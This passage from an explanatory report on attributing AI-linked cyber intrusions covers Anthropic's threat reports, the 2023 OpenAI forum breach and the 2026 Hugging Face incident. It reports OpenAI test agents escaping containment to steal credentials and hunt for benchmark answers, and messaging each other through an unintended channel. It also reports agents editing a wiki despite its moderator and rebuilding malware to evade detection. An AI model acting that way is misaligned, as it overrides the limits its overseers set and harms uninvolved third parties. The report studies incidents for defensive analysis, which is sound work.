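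### Midnight Blizzard and the hotel networks

Anthropic showed much more of its evidence in September 2026, when it described a group called GTG-20006. Other companies had already investigated part of the same activity, so outsiders could compare several accounts.

In the summer of 2026, attackers were taking over the equipment that runs guest Wi-Fi in hotels and conference centres. When a guest's computer looked up a familiar web address, the equipment could direct the computer to the attackers' server instead. Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues described the campaign for the security firm ReliaQuest on 23 July, in *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*. They thought the methods resembled those of APT28, the GRU group behind the TV5Monde attack, but did not attribute the campaign to that group. They had found no shared servers, reused code or revealing mistake by an operator. They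 also noticed that these attackers redirected every lookup, whereas APT28 had earlier redirected only selected ones.

Eight days later, Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* attributed the campaign to Storm-2945, which Microsoft considers part of Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR), not to the GRU. If Microsoft is right, an attribution to APT28 would have named the correct country but the wrong service, a mistake ESET probably made in the Polish case. ReliaQuest avoided that mistake by describing only a resemblance.

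Microsoft's evidence also mostly concerned methods. Storm-2945 and an earlier part of Midnight Blizzard copied victims' email in similar ways, approached people through messaging apps, and chose much the same kinds of victim. Both used device code phishing, in which a victim enters a code on a genuine Microsoft page and unknowingly signs the attacker in. Microsoft probably had data that ReliaQuest lacked, because it runs the email accounts that the attackers wanted, but it did not state a confidence level.

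Anthropic could add details of the attackers' activity that did not involve hotels or Microsoft accounts. It found more than 20 targets in the group's planning and live operations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built and who supplied the parts. They took over WhatsApp accounts and copied Russian and Ukrainian conversations, and at least two former senior Ukrainian officials were among the targets.

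These details strengthen the case that a state was responsible, since most of the stolen material would be more useful to an army at war with Ukraine than to a thief. One operator, who used the name JackPoterz, also spoke Russian. But the evidence is much less useful for telling the SVR from the GRU, because both would want to know about Ukrainian drones.

Anthropic worded its attribution more cautiously than it had in 2025, although it published more evidence.

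| | GTG-1002, November 2025 | GTG-20006, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A Chinese state-sponsored group | "Consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard |
| Confidence level | High | None given |
| Individuals | None described | A Russian speaker with a known alias |
| Tools | Open-source programs, by type | Named malware for Windows, Android and iOS |
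| Indicators | None | Published |
| Outside investigation | None cited | Microsoft's report on the hotel campaign |

"Consistent with" is a low standard, since the same evidence can be consistent with several suspects. Some press coverage was firmer. The Reuters story kept Anthropic's qualification, but the headline of Martin (2026), *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, omitted it.

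Readers can confirm that the companies were describing the same operation. All four web domains in Microsoft's list of indicators also appear in ReliaQuest's. Anthropic names Windows malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft describes a program that installs itself as "Cloud Sync Service", so these are probably the same program.

It is harder to say how far Microsoft and Anthropic confirm each other's view of the culprit. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and Anthropic then referred to Microsoft's report. Microsoft and Anthropic may each have contributed evidence that the other lacked, which would strengthen their shared conclusion. But their agreement should count for less than if they had worked separately.

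### How AI use weakens older evidence

The GTG-20006 attackers had AI agents check whether security products could detect their malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the program until the product no longer detected it. A file fingerprint identifies one exact version of a program, so it won't match the versions the agents build later. If the agents rewrite enough of the code, comparisons with older malware also become less useful.

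Programming style is also becoming weaker evidence of who wrote a program. One of the programs in the hotel campaign had full explanatory comments and was so uniform in style that Microsoft suspected an AI model had helped write it. Like the script that CERT Polska found in Poland, such code may reveal more about the model than about the person who used it. But it can still show what the author intended, even when it doesn't identify them. The comments in this program explained the reason for each evasive step and referred to the Microsoft detection rules it was meant to avoid.

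Mistakes in language once helped investigators guess an attacker's mother tongue. Anthropic traced a network of fake news sites to a French advertising company that had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Attackers can use a model to polish a phishing email or ransom note just as easily. They still have to instruct the model, and many do so in their own language. Some of the evidence of an attacker's language is therefore now in the AI provider's records instead of the victim's, which is how Anthropic can describe attackers as French-speaking or Chinese-speaking.

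Evidence of attackers' working hours has also shifted from the victim to the AI provider. GTG-10007's agents kept looking for software flaws while their operators were away. In one GTG-1002 intrusion, Claude worked for one to four hours on steps that took the human operator two to ten minutes to review and approve. The victim's logs would mostly record when the software was running. The provider can see when a person gave an order, but Anthropic estimated that people made only four to six critical decisions per campaign, too few to establish a routine.

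Even tradecraft may become less distinctive. Several of the groups in the September report used PentAGI, a free system for running AI agents that attack networks, or something derived from it. Groups that rely on the same system will tend to intrude in the same way.

In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, investigators began with a 30% chance that actor X had robbed the Danish firm, and the evidence from the code and working hours raised this to 77%. If everyone's AI-written code looks alike and everyone's agents work all night, both likelihood ratios fall to 1, and the same two findings would leave the probability at 30%.

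#### Lone operators

Anthropic wrote in its September report that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, attributes the change to AI models doing work that once required a team. An intruder's skill was never very reliable evidence that a state was responsible, and Anthropic's cases weaken it further.

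GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist working alone, attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist worked through a list of 42 targets and broke into at least 14. At least four of the break-ins used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The activist also built a search engine that combined the stolen records with tens of millions of rows of leaked data, so that anyone could look up the movement's supporters by name. An investigator who knew only about the victims and the new flaw could easily have suspected a hostile government.

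Anthropic chose to report the most notable and novel operations it had found, and Martin points out that it gave no overall figures for misuse. So readers cannot tell whether lone operators now account for most campaigns of this kind or only a few.

Anthropic's argument also complicates its own earlier attribution. In 2025 it described GTG-1002 as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, working on a scale typical of states. If one activist with stolen API keys can now do something similar, that description is poor evidence of state sponsorship. Anthropic partly conceded this at the time by warning that less experienced groups could carry out such attacks. The attribution to China therefore depends even more on evidence that the company did not publish.

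### What still identifies people

Attackers who use AI still need servers, domain names and money, and these can lead investigators to them. Capraro and colleagues were highly confident that one actor ran all four domains in the hotel campaign, partly because the registration details matched. They also published the email address used to register the domains. Anthropic could trace the French advertising company's roughly 70 fake news sites to one operator, even though the sites looked independent, because the company had registered them all within ten weeks and hosted them together.

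Attackers also remain careless. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, known as frkoo, ran ten rented servers that downloaded 1.8 million Android app files and searched them for passwords. The operation was efficient, but frkoo exposed the address of one server and several access codes for the bots that handled the stolen data. Frkoo was also building a shop for stolen payment cards, on a domain that imitated the French national police, and used a victim's stolen API key for some of the work. The key hid who was using the AI by making the activity look like the victim's, but it also linked a string of intrusions to the shop, a business with customers and a public address.

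Some of this evidence may also weaken. GTG-20006 used AI to choose and register its domains and to set up its servers, which leaves less room for personal habits. But an automated process that repeats the same settings can also create a recognisable pattern, and an attacker who lets an AI model handle the details may not notice what the model has left exposed.

Published cases probably make attackers look more careless than they are, because investigators cannot describe attackers they failed to trace. Attackers' mistakes also tend to reveal who did the work rather than who ordered it. For example, Anthropic identified the French advertising company but could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles.

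Attackers' use of AI mainly weakens the evidence investigators have early, such as code and language. It has less effect on the registration records, payments and accumulated mistakes they collect later. Attributions made in the first week may therefore become less reliable even if those made after a year do not. The main exception is when the attacker used a commercial model under a traceable account, because the provider may then have good evidence about a person from the start.

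### What an outsider can check

OpenAI and Google also publish accounts of attackers who misuse AI. Martin found that Anthropic's September report included in-depth analysis of individual campaigns and indicators that security teams could use, both of which similar reporting from OpenAI lacked. By that comparison, outsiders can test less of what OpenAI reports.

Google is in a different position because it owns Mandiant, the security firm that identified Unit 61398. Google can in principle compare what an attacker typed into Gemini, its AI model, with what Mandiant's investigators found on a victim's network. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) accordingly covers attackers' use of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini. This wider view should help Google avoid mistaking a failed attack for a successful one, or the user of a stolen account for its owner.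 But outsiders cannot inspect the prompts typed into Gemini, and the same is true of Anthropic's models.

With a list of indicators, network defenders can search their own logs for the same domains and servers, and researchers can look up who registered them or compare malware samples. None of them can check the link between those servers and a particular AI account, because only the provider has the records that show it. If Anthropic connected JackPoterz with the wrong server, people outside the company probably wouldn't notice.

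A provider can still show where its conclusions came from. When describing propaganda cases, Anthropic says how it found the activity and who else contributed. For example, its investigation of a pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, which had also independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic gives less of this information about the intrusions and mostly describes what the attackers did.

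The provider, like a victim, also gains from naming a foreign state as the attacker, because it then looks less negligent. But it could have avoided the bad publicity by saying nothing. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google and founded Meta's team for disrupting such threats, noted that the public knew about these cases only because Anthropic had investigated and disclosed them. He warned that companies will stop making such disclosures if nobody rewards or requires them.

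The conflict of interest is greatest when a developer accuses a competitor. In the September report, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese company Alibaba and accused it of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to train its own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic was the alleged victim, the investigator and a commercial rival. Three American security agencies had accused Chinese AI companies of the same practice that week, which gives the general charge some support. But the figures for Alibaba come from Anthropic's own account records, and nobody else can check them.

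## Intrusions at AI companies and the first answers given

AI developers sometimes have to work out who broke into their systems, and since July 2026 several have also had to admit that their models broke into someone else's. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has been in both positions. After a theft in 2023, its executives decided what kind of culprit was responsible and told neither the public nor the police. In 2026, OpenAI took days to realise that it had caused an intrusion at Hugging Face, a New York company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

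### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so the theft apparently did not include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The public learned of the theft in July 2024 from a *New York Times* article that relied on two unnamed sources. The Star republished the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

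OpenAI executives told employees about the theft at a meeting in April 2023. According to the two people, they did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought that national security was not at risk. In their view, the hacker was a private individual and had "no known ties" to any foreign state. OpenAI did not report the theft to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

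Unlike the argument about customers, the argument about national security depends on who the hacker was, and "no known ties" is weaker than it sounds. In the Danish case, Anton is also a private individual, and the wind-turbine firm would not know of any ties between him and a government unless it found the broker.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the executives initially saw a 20% chance that the hacker worked for a state, and that a company investigating alone would miss such a connection 70% of the time. Finding no ties would then lower the chance only to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.80), or about 15%. If the FBI, with its informants and intercepted messages, would miss a connection only 20% of the time, its failure to find ties would lower the chance to about 5%.

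So the executives' belief gave them a reason not to involve the people best placed to test it. Nobody seems to have tested it publicly since. OpenAI does not appear to have named the hacker or published its evidence, and there are no known criminal charges. The belief may well be right, because lone hackers greatly outnumber state hackers and are capable of breaking into a staff forum.

Victims often benefit from blaming a state, but OpenAI had not announced the breach, and blaming a private hacker made it easier to keep quiet about it. There is no evidence that this incentive influenced the executives.

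Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed a programme at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo after the breach. He argued that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. If the hacker was a private individual, as the executives said, that supports his argument, because a government could presumably get in too.

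OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He said OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI said that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

The executives had some support for thinking the stakes were low. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that it would probably not do society great harm if somebody else owned her company's latest technology. But her argument was about what a thief could do with the technology, and it would have applied equally to a foreign government.

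### Hugging Face, July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and stopped an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder had opened some internal datasets and taken several credentials. Hugging Face did not name a culprit and said it did not know which AI model the agents used. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists.

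Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that there was still no public attribution, and warned more generally that state hackers and cybercriminals were starting to build such tools. By then OpenAI was close to identifying the source. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event | What people concluded |
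|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags activity inside OpenAI's research network | Responders trace it to a test of AI agents and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken over an internal software service | It takes the service offline, fixes it and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face sees an AI-driven attack by an unknown party |
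| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | OpenAI is a customer whose data may be affected |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI leads to a test called ExploitGym | OpenAI sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The companies compare stolen credentials | They are probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes an announcement | Its own models were responsible |

The date of the first contact is slightly uncertain. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), compiled from a talk OpenAI gave in early August, puts it on 16 July, the day of Hugging Face's announcement. In both versions, OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim.

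OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations almost by accident. While looking into the alert of 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and it contacted Hugging Face so the company could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its own investigators had found that the attacker took them. It said its evidence also included the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

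This is unusually good evidence for an attribution made nine days after an intrusion began. Each company had gathered its part separately, and coincidence would be a poor explanation for both having the same credentials and the same account. OpenAI's admission strengthens the evidence because OpenAI could expect only embarrassment and legal trouble from it, whereas a ransomware gang gains a reputation by claiming an attack.

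The admission still made OpenAI's detection look better than it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The team did find the activity inside OpenAI's network, but only on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI noticed the agents' hacking well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had learned of it.

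The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* also noted that OpenAI said the models had used stolen credentials, whereas Hugging Face said the intruder had got in with a malicious dataset. If the companies had not already matched their evidence, an outsider could reasonably have wondered whether they were describing the same attack. OpenAI's August report describes both methods as parts of a single intrusion.

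### The models and the company

According to OpenAI, its agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, and no person chose the target. Attribution therefore means identifying who was responsible for the intrusion, even though no person carried it out.

Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, thought that talk of an AI "going rogue" obscured who was responsible. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he summarized the message as "It went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model." The criticism is partly fair, because OpenAI chose the test, ran it with reduced safeguards and was supposed to keep the agents contained. But OpenAI said publicly that the models were its own and that it had been testing them. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious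 intent.

The claim that OpenAI's models carried out the intrusion is separate from the claim that OpenAI is responsible for it, much like the claims about Anton and his employer. The evidence for the first is very strong. The second depends on how much care a company owes to others when it tests a dangerous system, which can't be determined from logs. State officials have begun to look into it. The Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and others asked the company to preserve documents, according to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

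### A suspect missing from the list

Before 20 July, neither company seems to have considered that an AI developer's own test might be the source. Hugging Face said the model could be either a commercial one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. In either case, a human attacker would have chosen to use the model for a crime. In fact, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards itself to measure what its models could do.

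An analyst who leaves a suspect off the list has in effect given that suspect a probability of zero. Later evidence cannot correct this, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. For example, an investigator who finds a well-known company's server in an attacker's traffic will naturally assume that the attacker has broken into that company too, and may not consider the company a suspect. The assumption is often right, as it presumably was when ESET made it about the children's programming school in Vladivostok. It is not clear when Hugging Face found OpenAI's server name or what it concluded from it, but the obvious explanation would have been that OpenAI was another victim.

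Other clues were ambiguous. Hugging Face correctly noticed that the agents seemed to run on a framework built for security research, but criminals use such frameworks too. The agents had also worked through public services and other people's accounts, so tracing network addresses would have led to bystanders. Hugging Face's investigators tried to separate the real damage from "decoy activity", but some of that activity may not have been a decoy, since OpenAI later described agents pursuing different tasks and getting in one another's way.

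It was reasonable for Hugging Face to overlook the possibility of an attack by AI agents, because no such case was publicly known. OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. A search limited to suspects with a record would have missed the agents, as in the Polish case.

OpenAI had less excuse, because some of its staff had evidence that its test environment was failing to keep agents off the open internet as designed. Anyone who trusted the design would naturally rule the agents out, but in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The team also saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a channel not meant for this, and responders came across that channel again on 27 June.

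According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message channel or understand why it mattered, and they dealt with the outage as a broken internal service. A week and a half later, OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, read the company's announcement. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

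An AI developer usually has an attacker's prompts and account records. OpenAI also had logs of the agents' commands and written reasoning, in which one agent remarked that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential. OpenAI had this evidence, the best in the case, while the intrusion was under way, but for a week nobody there had a reason to look for it.

### Models that refused to help the investigators

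Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, too many to read by hand in a few days. It first gave them to leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which included the attacker's actual commands and malicious code. Hugging Face says this happened because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers. The model helped investigators reconstruct the sequence of events in hours, while Hugging Face said such work usually takes days. The refusals therefore probably caused little delay in this case, but a smaller company without the staff or hardware to run such a model could have lost much more time.

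The filters block such requests for a good reason. The GTG-1002 attackers had posed as security testers, and a provider that accepted this explanation from everyone would also help similar attackers. Hugging Face itself said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

Providers can instead verify defenders' identities before an attack and place fewer restrictions on them. OpenAI has such a programme but admitted Hugging Face only after the incident. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders need access to nearly the best models within hours or even minutes of an attack. An approval process that begins after the intrusion will usually be too slow for that.

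Using its own computers also let Hugging Face avoid sending the stolen credentials or the attacker's commands to anyone else. It gave confidentiality as the reason, but the later attribution adds another. Hugging Face did not say which commercial models it had tried. If OpenAI's were among them, Hugging Face had submitted its evidence to the company whose models had carried out the attack, and that company's filters had blocked it. Nobody knew this at the time, but an investigator who thinks an AI developer may be involved should hesitate to send the evidence to that developer's model.

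### How the account grew

The attribution to OpenAI has not changed since 21 July, but many of the details have. The company first blamed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its existing models, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. In August it added that the prototype had driven most of the intrusion. These changes refined the attribution, as later corrections refined the history of Stuxnet.

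The list of those affected also grew on 28 July, when OpenAI said that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). The agents had used one of the four accounts to relay their traffic and another to store their data, and had only read from the other two.

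The starting date also moved earlier. The first announcement gave no dates for the agents' activity, but in August OpenAI traced the earliest messages between agents to May. It also reported that on 13 May an agent had used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file, and that on 26 May other agents had used six more. OpenAI said it had no evidence connecting the 26 May activity with the July intrusion.

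Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, later found signs of more extensive activity in May. The agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and mapped part of the company's network, according to *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had privately notified Hugging Face after reviewing these findings. Researchers who looked at the findings thought the activity resembled reconnaissance, but neither they nor OpenAI found direct evidence linking it to the July attack. The agents may have been looking for answers to other tasks. Calling the activity preparation assumes a plan, which is natural with human intruders but riskier with agents that worked on separate tasks.

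*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, notes that Hugging Face also revised its account, replacing a firm statement about test answers with one about apparent connections. The post argues that such changes are not a failure as long as companies disclose and date them. This is right, and UnitedHealth did less when it stopped saying that it suspected a state. But dated updates show only what a company has chosen to correct.

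Outsiders have checked a small part of the story. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what the agents had done, and they published 91 pages. But Fortune (2026) reported that their assignment covered only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June and the days in which OpenAI worked out that it was responsible. CrowdStrike validated key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI for information about who at the company knew what before 20 July.

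### Other developers and later cases

In the weeks after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, Sabin reported. The timing suggests that companies began to search their records once they knew what to look for, although they may also have found it easier to disclose such incidents after OpenAI had.

Outsiders uncovered another case. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* reports that AI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to DseWiki, a small German site for programmers, over about three months and resisted the moderator's attempts to remove their posts. The agents used the site as a message board. On 4 September, Reuters published strong circumstantial evidence that they belonged to OpenAI. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the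 company kept quiet about the incident for weeks and confirmed that the agents were its own only after the Reuters report.

Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites, and that their activity had begun earlier and continued later than researchers had first reported. On one of the sites, which the FBI runs, the agents collected crime statistics meant for the public, using access codes that someone had left exposed online. Anyone at the FBI who saw only the use of those codes in the logs would have had little reason to suspect an AI company's research department.

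The wiki case matters for attribution because the outsiders got the answer right without access to OpenAI's records. OpenAI made the connection itself in July, after Hugging Face had confirmed a match, but in September the public learned of the connection because journalists had made it first. A developer's silence is therefore poor evidence that its models were not involved, since the developer may not have noticed their involvement or may have decided not to disclose it.

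Investigators now have reason to consider AI developers' tests as a possible source of an intrusion, but it is hard to say how much weight to give that possibility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 intrusions by AI agents come from such tests. Suppose also that the agents search for answers to an AI benchmark in 70% of those intrusions and in 0.5% of the others. Tests would then account for 7 of the intrusions that involved such a search, and ordinary attackers for about 5. An investigator who found that the intruder had searched for benchmark answers should therefore put the chance that the intrusion came from a test at nearly 60%, up from 1%.

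The 0.5% would rise if attackers learned to exploit it. A thief could have an agent open a few benchmark files before reaching the customer database, and the victim might then spend its first days contacting AI companies. If the figure rose to 5%, the same finding would put the chance of a runaway test at about 12%. Matching credentials and server names against a developer's own records is a much better check, but it requires the developer's cooperation.

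## What to do before the attacker is known

An AI developer that finds an intruder in its systems has to make most of its decisions within hours or days, usually before it can know who the intruder is. Few of these decisions depend on the intruder's identity. For example, the developer can shut the intruder out without knowing whether it is a thief, a spy or one of its own AI agents. A public accusation does depend on identity, because accusing the wrong government does harm.

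### Which decisions depend on the culprit

| Decision | Does it depend on who did it? |
|---|---|
| Containing the intrusion | Hardly at all |
| Replacing credentials | Hardly at all; it depends on what the intruder could reach |
| Calling the authorities | Hardly at all |
| Warning peers | A little; they need indicators more than a name |
| Banning accounts | A little; it depends mainly on what the user did |
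| Checking whether anyone copied model weights | Partly; a more capable suspect justifies a deeper search |
| Naming a culprit | Entirely |
| Asking a government to retaliate | Entirely, including who gave the orders |

An intruder who loses one way in may have another, so responders sometimes watch for a few hours before they cut off access. That delay is hard to justify once the intruder is close to the model weights, because a developer cannot get a copied model back.

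A developer that replaces its credentials should keep a secure record of the old ones. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials and discovered that they were investigating the same incident.

It makes little sense for a company to decide who broke in without first calling the authorities, as OpenAI's executives did in 2023, because the authorities may be able to help identify the intruder. Legal deadlines may also force the company to report the intrusion before it knows who was responsible.

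Peers can block a server without knowing who rents it. They can also search their own logs for it, and what they find may help identify the attacker. Anthropic says it gives authorities and industry partners intelligence from the misuse cases it disrupts, where appropriate.

A developer can ban an account for using its model to attack others without knowing who the attacker is, because the conduct is reason enough. The ban also ends the supply of new prompts to study, so the developer should save the evidence first. If the attacker is using a stolen API key, the developer should also tell the key's owner, who may not know about the theft.

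### Acting on a suspicion without publishing it

How sure a developer needs to be before it acts depends on what each possible mistake would cost. All the costs here are invented. Suppose that a deeper search of the company's systems costs 5 units and that an undetected state intruder would cost it 500. If p is the probability that a state is responsible, skipping the search costs 500 × p on average. The search is therefore worthwhile when

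500 × p > 5, or p > 1%.

Few investigators could honestly say in the first week that the chance of a state intruder is below 1%, so the developer should nearly always search. Even if the search would find only half of all state intruders, the threshold for searching would rise from 1% to just 2%.

Now suppose that wrongly naming a state costs 20 and withholding a correct name costs 2. Naming the state then costs 20 × (1 − p) on average, and staying silent costs 2 × p. The developer should name the state only when

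2 × p > 20 × (1 − p), or p > 20 ÷ 22, which is about 91%.

A developer that estimates a 30% chance that a state was responsible should therefore search its systems as if a state had broken in, but should not say that one did. The same estimate supports both decisions because a false accusation does more harm than a needless search. The developer should label the search as a precaution, so that nobody reports it in a public filing as a finding that a state was responsible.

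Only the ratio of the two costs matters for the naming threshold.

| Cost of a wrong name | Cost of withholding a correct one | Name the state above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 2 | 91% |
| 100 | 2 | 98% |

A victim that wrongly blames a foreign government may benefit for a while, but the claim harms the accused country, peers who prepare for the wrong attacker, and officials who rely on it. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to require too little evidence before naming an attacker. A company that does a lot of business in the suspect's country may instead require too much, as Palo Alto Networks reportedly did with its report on TGR-STA-1030.

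The company has to estimate the probability of the exact claim it wants to publish. If investigators are 95% sure that a state was responsible, and 80% sure which state it was if so, the chance that they have the right country is 76% (0.95 × 0.80). If the threshold for both claims is 91%, the company could say that a state was responsible but should not name it.

### Security levels based on capability

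A developer has to choose its defences before there is any intrusion to attribute. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels for this purpose. At each level, the defences should usually be able to stop attackers up to a given capability.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack indiscriminately |
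| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and seizing the building by force. It estimated how feasible each would be for five categories of attacker. A protective measure generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against. Eight methods were probably feasible only for the two most capable categories, so a developer aiming for level 3 could skip defenses against those.

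RAND labeled each category with a typical attacker but defined the categories by resources and capabilities. A criminal gang with a state's resources would therefore count as a level 4 or 5 threat. RAND put outside criminals and insiders together at level 3 because defending against them takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. So a developer can plan for a level without deciding whether China, a gang or an employee is the most likely attacker.

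The same measures also determine how much investigators can find out afterwards. At level 2, a developer keeps its weights on a limited number of monitored systems and logs sensitive access. At level 4, it adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND notes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes. If a model's weights fill 2,000 gigabytes and the hardware lets out 10 gigabytes a day, investigators can work out that an intruder who was inside for a week took at most 3.5% of the weights by that route, even if they don't know who the intruder was.

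The same check may be inconclusive if researchers keep copies of the weights on many machines, especially if the intruder could edit the logs. RAND includes hardware protection for those logs only at level 4. A developer below that level should be cautious about announcing that nobody copied its weights, because the attackers it is least able to stop are also best able to erase the evidence.

Even a conclusive check of the weights would not show whether an intruder had taken the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to design knowledge, which someone can reveal in a brief conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. A hacker took this kind of information from OpenAI's staff forum in 2023.

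The levels are rough because they come from averaged expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about what states can do. RAND thought its estimates might understate the threat, because most advanced state operations never become public. It intended the levels as a starting point for a company's security team, not as a standard to certify against. Others have since begun to write a standard for the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

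### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Its report relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying they were "not even fully" at that level.

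Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, since much of what separates one level from the next can't be seen from outside. But in a risk report in August, Anthropic itself had described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and had added that no leading developer was secure enough against them. The exact level is therefore uncertain, but at least for Anthropic, the company's own account supports the main point that a capable state could probably get in.

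Higher security levels would be expensive and could also slow the development of new models. Mehta (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that, according to Rosen, the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and should be required to.

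A company's security level should also affect whom it suspects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 950 serious attempts on a developer's weight servers and states make 50. Defences near level 3 might stop 98% of the criminals' attempts but only 40% of the states'. Then 19 criminal attempts and 30 state attempts would succeed, and states would account for 61% of the intrusions. Weaker defences that stopped half of the criminals' attempts and a tenth of the states' would let 475 criminal attempts and 45 state attempts succeed, so states would account for only about 9%.

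The better a system keeps criminals out, the more seriously its owner should take the possibility that a successful intruder is a state. A break-in at a poorly guarded staff forum is much weaker evidence about who the intruder is, even if the developer guards its weights well. Employees and the developer's own models are already past the outer defences, so the developer has to consider them separately.

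### Retaliation when the culprit is uncertain

A government that retaliates against an intruder usually hopes to deter the next one. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses game theory to analyse how deterrence works when the victim is unsure who attacked.

Their model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and it does so if the benefit outweighs the added risk of retaliation. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all of its evidence. It may detect an attack that did not happen, miss one that did, or suspect the wrong attacker. It then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

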